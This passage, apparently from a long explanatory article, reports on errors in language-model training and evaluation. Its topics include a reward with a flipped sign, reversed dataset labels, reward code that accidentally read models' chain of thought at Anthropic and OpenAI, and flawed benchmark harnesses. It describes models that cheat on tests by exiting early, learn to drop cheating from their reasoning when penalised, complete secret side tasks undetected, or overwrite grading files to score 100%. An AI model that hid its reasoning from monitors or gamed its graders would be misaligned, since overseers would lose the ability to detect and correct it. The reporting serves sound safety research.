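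A reviewer could probably have caught the misplaced line in DeepSpeed too, by following the code through two small batches, which would have shown that the second never reached the copying step. A reviewer in a hurry would be more likely to check only that the line was there. Anyone who printed a single training example and checked which tokens were marked could have seen the missing end-of-reply token in GLM-5.3-Flash.

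The swapped tables in gpt-oss-20b are a harder case. The coding agent Amazon used found them by reading the code, but it found only two of the 32 silent problems that way before any test did. A reader would probably have missed the weights that rounded back to their old values, because the code was correct and the problem was the size of the numbers.

The averaging error would almost certainly have got past a rested reviewer. *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, an undated discussion on Hugging Face's forum, provides some direct evidence. A user who had been looking at the code for a day and a half asked whether averaging was "plain wrong" and thought the program should simply add up the gradients. The person who replied defended averaging as the natural extension of how the loss already worked. Neither suggested counting the tokens, though both were looking at the right line and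 apparently had no deadline.

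## A reward with the wrong sign

The averaging and DeepSpeed errors made models somewhat worse at what their developers wanted, but a reward with the wrong sign can make a model very good at the opposite. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, during an early attempt to train a language model on human judgements, and the researchers described it in one paragraph of their paper.

### A night of training at OpenAI

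*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, to continue passages from books in a happy tone. No simple program can score happiness, so paid labellers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model to predict those choices, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. The researchers told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

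Then a refactor, meant only to tidy the code, introduced a bug that reversed the reward. Training now pushed the model towards whatever the labellers liked least. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. This output, which the paper calls "maximally bad", was still fluent.

The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers stop the production line, could have prevented it by allowing any labeller to halt training. This implies that labellers were reading the faulty model's output during the run. In the team's live set-up, labellers' choices typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote a sample, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). Careful labelling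 would not have helped, because the better the reward model became at recognising offensive text, the more precisely the reversed sign steered GPT-2 towards it.

### What the KL penalty does

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the labellers judged. If nothing restrains the model in training, it finds strings that score well and mean nothing. Ziegler and colleagues print samples from such a run, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, they added a *KL penalty*, a term that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour:

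R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the opening passage, y is a continuation and r is the reward model's score. The starting model gives the continuation a probability of ρ(y|x), and the model in training gives it π(y|x). The logarithm is positive if training has made the continuation more likely. Its average over everything the model in training writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. β sets the strength of the penalty, so training maximises the average of r, minus β times the divergence.

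With two terms, there are four possible combinations of signs.

| Score r | KL term | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Added | Subtracted | Fluent text that labellers like (the intended objective) |
| Subtracted | Subtracted | Fluent text that labellers like least |
| Added | Added | Gibberish |
| Subtracted | Added | Gibberish |

When the KL term is subtracted, the best possible model has an exact form:

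π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Reversing the score changes r to −r and nothing else. The factor ρ keeps the text fluent in both cases, because a string that the starting model would almost never write stays very unlikely unless its score is enormous.

Adding the KL term rewards the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best strategy is to put all the probability on a single string, which earns ±r + β log(1/ρ). The second term grows without limit as the string becomes less likely under the starting model. GPT-2 chose from 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish with a tiny probability. These strings score higher than any sensible sentence, whichever sign r has.

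### A small worked example

Suppose the model can write only four texts and β is 0.5. We get the last two columns by multiplying each starting probability by e^(2r), or by e^(−2r) if the reward is reversed, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Text | Starting probability | Reward | After training, correct sign | After training, reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 60% | 1 | 92% | 2% |
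| Neutral | 39% | 0 | 8% | 9% |
| Explicit | 1% | −3 | 0.0005% | 90% |
| Gibberish | Almost 0 | 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

With the correct sign, the cheerful text gets a weight of 0.6 × e² = 4.43 out of a total of 4.82. With the reward reversed, the explicit text gets 0.01 × e⁶ = 4.03 out of 4.51, so its share of the texts rises from 1% to about 90%.

The effect can be stronger in practice. Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 for one summarising task. With that value, explicit text would make up practically 100% of the output in this example, which is consistent with their report that the model wrote only such text.

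If the KL term is added instead, and the starting model would write the gibberish once in a trillion times, the gibberish earns 0.5 × log(10¹²) = 13.8. The cheerful text earns at most 1.3 with the correct reward, and the explicit text earns at most 5.3 with the reversed one, so the gibberish earns the most with either reward.

A model that writes gibberish is only a nuisance, because anyone who reads a line of its output will discard the model. The penalty that Ziegler and colleagues added to keep their model's text readable also kept it readable when the reward had the wrong sign.

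### Which signs the bug flipped

The paper's description of the bug seems at first to contradict its result. According to the paper, the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which "would usually produce incoherent text", and also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Taken literally, this description matches the bottom row of the table of signs, where the output is gibberish.

The description makes sense if "the reward" means the total R, which already contains the penalty. Reversing R alone turns r − β KL into −r + β KL, and the result is incoherent text, as the paper states. If the bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the penalty changed sign twice and the score only once:

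−(r + β KL) = −r − β KL

This matches the second row, where the score is reversed but the penalty works. A user called Writer, who posted a video script about the incident on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads it the same way and suggests that one inverted quantity fed into both the penalty and the total. Writer also notes that OpenAI has never revealed the exact details. The double reversal is therefore an inference, though it is hard to see how else the model could have stayed fluent.

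Programmers can easily confuse these signs because the same penalty can appear with either one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual arrangement, in which the code subtracts the penalty from the reward. In GRPO, a popular training method, the code adds it to the loss instead. Both are correct because training raises the reward and lowers the loss. But a programmer who moves the penalty between the two has to change its sign, and the program will still run if they forget.

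### Asleep, but not necessarily tired

Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post states who introduced the bug, at what hour, or whether there was a deadline, and no source reports that the programmer was tired. In Writer's script, a researcher changes the code "one night before heading home", but OpenAI's accounts don't support that detail.

The incident is good evidence about how errors are detected. The run continued overnight while no one who could stop it was awake, and the output was so obviously wrong that even an exhausted engineer would probably have noticed it. But the researchers may have been alert when they wrote the code.

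Ziegler and colleagues name complexity as another cause of trouble. Their live system collected labels, retrained the reward model and adjusted GPT-2 all at once, and they found it hard to debug one part without switching the rest off. They planned to switch to working in batches, with the reward model frozen while the language model trained. That would make faults easier to trace, whether or not the programmers were tired.

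### A penalty that hardly restrains the model

The KL term can also fail even when its sign is correct. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several open-source projects and papers compute its gradient incorrectly. The code estimates the divergence from texts the model has just written, then differentiates the estimate as if the choice of texts were fixed. The calculation therefore omits the effect of adjusting the weights on which texts the model writes.

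For the simplest estimate, log π − log ρ, the omission is fatal. The starting model ρ doesn't change, so the average gradient is

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇(Σ π) = ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The estimate itself is correct on average, so a graph of it would look fine, but on average it doesn't pull the model back at all.

GRPO uses a more elaborate estimate, and the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* warns that nearly every implementation gets it wrong. The guide says the penalty then barely restrains the model, even with a reasonable β, and recommends putting the penalty in the reward instead of the loss for now. Programmers have copied this mathematical misunderstanding from one project to another, and more sleep would not have prevented it.

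### Top marks for the worst answers

Wrong labels can reverse a reward even if the training code is correct. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which an AI model criticises and scores answers from other models, and developers use the scores to train models to give better answers. In November 2023 Argilla, which makes software for inspecting such data, sorted the preferred answers by score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Some had the maximum score of 10 but a highly negative written criticism.

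dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, the bug report that followed, explains that answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. The error had also reached the data for Zephyr, another open model. Argilla trained its own model, Notus, on a different set of scores from the same dataset and reported that it was better, though this doesn't isolate the effect of the reversed labels.

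How much damage wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose people always agree on which of two answers is better, but someone swaps a random share s of the labels. A reward model that fits those labels perfectly will score the better answer higher by

log((1 − s)/s)

The reward gap is 2.2 if 10% of the labels are wrong, 0.85 if 30% are, and zero if 50% are. The reward points the wrong way only when more than half the labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which the gap shrank towards zero as the researchers swapped more labels. The UltraFeedback error was worse than the same number of random swaps because it gave top marks specifically to some of the worst answers.

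Part of the reward can also go missing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a reward with several terms, one of which applied only to tasks that came with a special instruction. In a pilot run, the instructions never reached the reward code, so that term was always zero, and the program raised no error. The team caught the fault before the main experiment, and their training program now will not start without the instructions. The paper points out that a mistake in analysing results can be fixed afterwards, whereas a model that exploits a faulty reward carries the fault in its weights.

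No AI company seems to have disclosed another complete reversal like the one in 2019. Such errors may be rare, or companies may find them early and see no reason to publish them.

### Wrong rewards that look healthy

The OpenAI error was obvious as soon as somebody looked at the output, because the text was explicit. Researchers have since deliberately used wrong rewards to train models on school and competition mathematics, where the effect is much harder to see.

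*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the answers wrong, most models did about as well on new problems as with clean data. Llama, a family of open models from Meta, got worse at mathematics once half the answers were wrong. But its training reward followed nearly the same curve however many answers were wrong, because it learned wrong answers almost as quickly as correct ones, so an engineer watching that curve would have had no reason to stop the run.

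The test score can also mislead. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that rewarding a model from Alibaba's Qwen family for incorrect answers still noticeably raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The same reward didn't help Llama and eventually made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that purely random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

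One likely explanation is that Qwen had seen the problems before. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Almost any training may then have drawn out answers the model already had. According to the review, the question is still open because other researchers have found gains in models outside the Qwen family. But most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. A rising score on an old test is therefore weak evidence that the reward has the right sign.

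### A disputed study of misleading answers

Faults in a reward can also distort research on AI safety. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method Ziegler and colleagues used. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers and reported that training made the model better at convincing them but not more accurate. They presented this as an unintended result of standard training.

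Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of the finding. They had meant to build on the study, but when they reran its reading-comprehension experiment, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers hadn't known.

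The code cut each story to 482 tokens, though the model could read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–89% of them as insufficient. The reward model received no story, so it could score whether an argument sounded convincing but couldn't check it. As a result, training rewarded persuasion and gave almost no reward for being right.

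When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two options.

Chandna and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the missing text alone made reward rise at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the harmful pattern didn't return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the switch of model or the new instructions may explain why it stopped getting worse. They also reran only one of the experiments, without human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

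In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers stand by their claim. They say the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also argue that training software commonly shortens text, and note that they never directly rewarded deceiving humans. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper doesn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier research it imitated had help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

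Hiding the story from the reward model may well have been deliberate, which would make it an undisclosed choice rather than a defect. The shortened stories are harder to defend, because the judge's lack of time is no reason to withhold the full text from the model that has to answer. The study still shows that a model can learn to persuade people when its training gives it little chance to be right, but it is much weaker evidence about training in which both the model and its judge can read the story.

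## Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Reward code can also receive too much information, rather than too little like the reward model in that study. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that some of their reward code had received the model's chain of thought, which both companies try to withhold from it. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and developers then lose one of their best ways to find out what the model is doing.

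### What a model learns when code scores its reasoning

Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment from 2025 in which a monitoring program watched a model for cheating. The model sometimes ended its tests early so that it seemed to have passed. The monitor caught 60% of these cases from the model's actions alone, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The researchers also penalised another model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. That model cheated less but didn't stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

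Suppose, for example, that a model can solve a programming task honestly 40% of the time, or cheat and pass the tests every time. One version of the reward code gives 1 point for passing. Another also reads the model's reasoning and subtracts 1 point if the model wrote that it plans to cheat.

| What the model does | Average reward if the code can't read the reasoning | Average reward if it can |
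|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

If the reward code can't read the model's reasoning, cheating raises the reward but hiding it adds nothing, so a monitor can still find the cheating and the developers can repair the task. Letting the code read the reasoning makes open cheating score lower than honest work, and some of the cheating disappears. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention now scores highest, and a model that tries it even occasionally will learn to do it more often. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor whose verdicts affect the reward may work well early in training and miss the cheating later.

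Reward code can have this effect even if it doesn't look for misconduct. The tricks Anthropic used to test its training monitors included a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader model accepts it. Confident reasoning might similarly sway a grader that can read it, and training would then favour such reasoning whether or not the model had grounds for its confidence.

Giving reward code access to the model's reasoning does no harm if the score doesn't depend on that reasoning. Nanochat's grader compares only the final number, so it would give the same score with or without the reasoning. Companies report the percentage of episodes in which the code had access to the reasoning. The percentage in which this changed the score may be much smaller.

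Keeping the reward code separate from the reasoning is not complete protection either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that developers may use the reasoning to find and repair tasks with faulty rewards. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less, even though no code scored the reasoning.

### The errors at Anthropic

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a "technical error" had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Reasoning could well affect those scores, whereas it wouldn't affect the output of a program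 that compares numbers. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's procedure for checking environments before training covered ways to cheat and instructions that didn't match the reward, and it caught numerous problems. But an environment can have a sound task and a correct score, with neither of these faults, and still pass the model's reasoning to its reward code.

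Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, describes two earlier cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In one, a separate error exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. It affected less than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they could still have influenced the model's behaviour.

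The older Claude Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, though apparently not through a coding error. Redwood attributes this to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid training on the reasoning. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had "continued" its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Opus 4.5 isn't among the models Anthropic listed as affected in April. Still, the history of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 shows that a company can state such a practice in good faith without knowing whether all its code follows it.

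### Did Mythos Preview learn to hide its reasoning?

Anthropic wrote in April that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. The most worrying result came from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and measures how often it completes the side task undetected. In runs with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable change" in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a similar private test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

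Another, more reassuring test checked whether the model was hiding information in its exact choice of words. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well, which suggests that it wasn't. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might be better at keeping secrets however its developers had trained it. Its training data is another possible cause. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Some of the earliest models in that chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models could have learned to do the same. Only a second training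 run without the error could distinguish between these explanations.

### Higher counts and more models

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covered the subject again and estimated how many training episodes had exposed the model's reasoning. The blogger thezvi quotes these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
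| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The 5.1% for Mythos Preview may not correct the 8% reported in April, because the August figures count only exposed episodes "that were trained on" and the April figure may have included episodes that Anthropic discarded. The August figures may also be too low, since Webull reports that Anthropic called the 2.7% a lower bound. Webull also reports that new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

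Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were closed before it found more. This suggests there were several separate faults, each of which someone had to discover, and makes it hard to be confident that none remain.

According to thezvi, Anthropic also came to a firmer view that the exposure had substantially harmed its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, citing SHADE-Arena as evidence. It saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to how the model reached its answers. These findings are compatible because a model can report its main line of thought accurately and still get better at leaving out a secret when it has a reason to.

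### The graders at OpenAI

OpenAI also has a policy against grading the chain of thought. In spring 2026 it built an automated system to detect violations and found some in past training runs. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well it could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

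OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review explains that the graders were language models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (full records of episodes).

OpenAI first argued that the reasoning seemed to have little effect on the graders. It compared a grader that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also argued that a general score for how well monitors can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

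Redwood's reviewer judged that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected OpenAI models. This is one informed person's estimate, and it doesn't cover Anthropic's models. Anthropic's exposure was larger, and the SHADE-Arena result gives reason for concern.

How persuasive the evidence is also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The company answered Redwood's most important questions by adding facts to its post, but it kept some information private, including how much computing power the training used. The reviewer considered the case reasonable if the missing facts support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people.

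### How small an effect could go unnoticed

The comparison of graders can detect only fairly large effects. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway. If so, access to the reasoning could change 1% of the scores without the comparison detecting it.

A rarer effect could still matter. In one scenario Redwood describes, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader penalizes it only in those. The model learns to stop mentioning the goal but still has it. The rest of its reasoning is unchanged, so the general monitoring score stays the same.

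The share of all trajectories involved would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be a slip.) Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. In that case, 0.0015% would be about 150 million tokens, and nobody knows how much training it takes to suppress such a rare remark.

OpenAI ran several experiments on this question. In all but one, reasoning was scored in more samples than for any released model, and the traits OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those traits. But training may change some traits faster than others, and a model might stop mentioning its goals before its tone changes.

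The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives another reason not to be alarmed. When researchers told GPT-5.4 Thinking to control what it wrote in its reasoning, for instance by answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome", it succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model that poor at following such instructions would struggle to hide a complicated plan. But training can remove a habit even if the model can't control its reasoning, so the result is little help in judging whether the model used to volunteer things that it no longer does.

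Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed signs of power-seeking or other worrying goals. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried something damaging, because the model would need to write out its reasoning to carry out a difficult plan. But developers would have a harder time finding out beforehand whether the model had such goals.

### Reasoning can become less useful without an error

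In both of its assessments, Redwood treats the accidents as only part of the problem. Models don't separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training that rewards polite, harmless answers can make the reasoning more guarded too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their thinking than OpenAI's models. He attributes this largely to the indirect effects of Anthropic's training and less to the accidental exposure.

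Later work at OpenAI also found that the trend doesn't depend on accidents. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that predict text better can also do more without writing down any reasoning. Both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

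Further training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes rewarding reasoning for how much it reveals about what the model goes on to do. The measure is conditional mutual information:

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Here X is the prompt, C the reasoning and Y the output, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose that, given only the prompt, the model is equally likely to cheat or not, which is one bit of uncertainty. The reasoning removes the whole bit if it always reveals the model's choice, and none of it if it is the same whether or not the model cheats. The method substantially restored monitoring in models after researchers had deliberately degraded their reasoning, including some models they had trained directly against a monitor.

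This is deliberate training on the chain of thought, which Anthropic and OpenAI try to avoid. A company using it would have to be confident that the measure rewards only informative reasoning. It would also have to know that its models needed the repair, which is difficult if the original error went unnoticed.

### A failure of process or a low priority

Redwood Research argues that the repeated errors show inadequate processes at Anthropic. It says the company should have changed them after the first error in Opus 4.6, at least enough to prevent another exposure of the same kind. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable way to catch such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

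The estimate of a few hours looks optimistic for Opus 4.6. Redwood assumed someone would read 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes were affected, the reader would almost certainly find one, but at the 0.2% that Anthropic later estimated for Opus 4.6, the chance is only about 18%. The case for building a check in advance is stronger, and OpenAI's automated system shows that one is feasible, though not what resources it required.

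Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on being able to monitor the model's reasoning, so protecting that ability was not a top priority. For that reason, Redwood doesn't treat these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The concession is partly fair, since Anthropic wrote in April that monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. But the April assessment also relied on Mythos Preview being bad at keeping secrets while it reasoned. By thezvi's account, the August report again used models' difficulty in leaving things out of their reasoning as evidence of safety. Training on the reasoning could weaken that evidence, so Anthropic had more reason to prevent it than Redwood suggests.

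Anthropic wrote that its process errors reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Anthropic has not publicly explained how the exposure happened. Redwood suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that many teams were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. This is at least plausible, because if 200 environments each had a 1% chance of the fault, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had it, even if everyone who built them was rested and careful. No published evidence seems to link either company's errors to fatigue or a deadline.

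### Other errors in the August report

One of the other errors that thezvi quotes from the August report affected the code that determines which words a model learns from. In training on example conversations, the loss is in effect

L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t, and the weight wₜ is 1 for tokens it should learn to write and 0 for the rest. Anthropic had built a dataset of conversations in which the assistant had already misbehaved and then owned up. Only the owning up should have had a weight of 1. A bug gave that weight to everything the assistant wrote, so training taught the model to misbehave as well as to confess.

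An early version of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was then about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a similar stage to continue harmful text that someone else had started in its name. Correcting the bug largely fixed the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty data. This avoided guessing what else the model might have picked up.

Another error affected a safeguard on the use of its models. For almost a year, conversations from a supplier of human feedback ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, because the conversations were labelled for internal use. They involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

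Anthropic had also repeated an earlier mistake by training later models on the transcripts of deceptive AI that had ended up in the training text of Claude Opus 4. It had tried to exclude them using canary strings, unique markers that identify documents developers should leave out of training, but other websites had copied the transcripts before the markers existed. A second filter searched for text similar to a reference collection, but that collection consisted mostly of code for running the experiments and left out most of the transcripts. The filters were also misconfigured for several generations of models, and teams had misunderstood one another about what the filtering should do. Anthropic found the problem while investigating a recent model's behaviour, and now suspects that every production model with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 learned from at least some of the transcripts.

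## Errors in evaluation harnesses

Anthropic found several of its training errors only because tests of a model gave odd results. The evaluation harness that runs such tests can also have defects, which affect what people believe about the model but not the model itself.

### Six steps from task to score

A harness sets up a task, calls the model, runs its tool calls, extracts the answer, scores it and combines the scores. An error at any of these steps can raise or lower the result.

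OSWorld, which tests how well models use a computer, relies partly on live websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the sites had changed. They estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46, so the drop could be that large only if the agent would have solved every one of them on working sites.

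An evaluation harness has to call the right model with the right settings. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time in some tests, including models that accept a million. Such a limit can only hurt a model's performance on long tasks. Anthropic reran the tests on the older Claude Opus 4.6, corrected that model's scores and reported that the company's earlier safety decisions still stood.

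A harness can call the wrong model without anyone noticing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that filters screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered any prompt the filters caught. Claude Code, a programming tool that some testers used as their harness, recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the log would have judged Fable 5 by Opus 4.8's answers on subjects important to safety.

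Errors in evaluation harnesses can make an agent's score too low or too high. In WebArena, a test of using websites, limits on how often agents could make requests stopped them from completing some tasks. SWE-Lancer, a programming test, let agents alter the files used to grade them, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without solving a single task.

The harness must then extract the answer from the model's output. Some mathematics tests assume that the answer follows a set label such as "Answer:", so a model that gives the right number in another form fails. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that assumptions of this kind lowered scores by 5.3%. WebArena is too lenient on some tasks because it checks only whether the correct phrase appears somewhere in the reply, so a wrong answer that contains the phrase can pass.

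The scoring rule can be wrong even if the harness reads the answer correctly. τ-bench tests customer service agents, and 38% of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the bookings alone, but the harness checks only that the bookings haven't changed, so an agent that returns empty replies passes all of these tasks. It scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scores 35%. Zhu and colleagues write that the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, which is true only for an agent that does nothing. A competent agent would refuse many of the impossible requests anyway, so the flaw raises its score by less.

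The last step combines the results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. Its researchers fit a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

odds of success = (h/t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that restrains the numbers in a fitted curve. Correcting it cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

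A mistake like this can affect the time horizons of stronger models more. When a model can do most of the tasks in a test, its time horizon depends on extending the curve beyond them, which magnifies small errors in the slope, β. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, which makes the odds of success 9. If β is 1, its time horizon is 9 hours, but if β is 1.1, it is only 7.4 hours, or 18% less. A model that completes half of the one-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour whatever β is.

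### An audit of ten benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a method of scoring them. Zhu and colleagues collected 17 for AI agents, mostly ones that leading AI companies use, and audited ten of them. They looked for two equivalences:

the model has the ability ⇔ it completes the task ⇔ the harness records a pass

Seven of the ten benchmarks examined had tasks that were broken or had shortcuts, and seven had graders that accepted bad work or rejected good work. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or code.

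Faults are common by those counts, but they are not always large. In WebArena, faults in matching and judging answers raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, but obscure ones would be less useful to study because companies don't quote them when they release a model.

The audit also changed scores on a benchmark directly relevant to safety, CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can break into web applications through real security flaws. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a particular command, but finding it didn't mean that the attack had worked. This error raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another grader recorded a success whenever anything contacted a certain server. Agents were supposed to reach that server only by manipulating the application, but they could also reach it directly. Blocking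 direct access reduced success rates by 10%. The researchers suspected a problem during trial runs because agents passed this part every time.

Both CVE-Bench errors made models look more dangerous than they were. A company that relied on those scores might have added protections it didn't need, which is wasteful but much less serious than leaving out necessary ones.

### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

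A few false results can distort an average if the score has no upper limit. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced an automated system for writing CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

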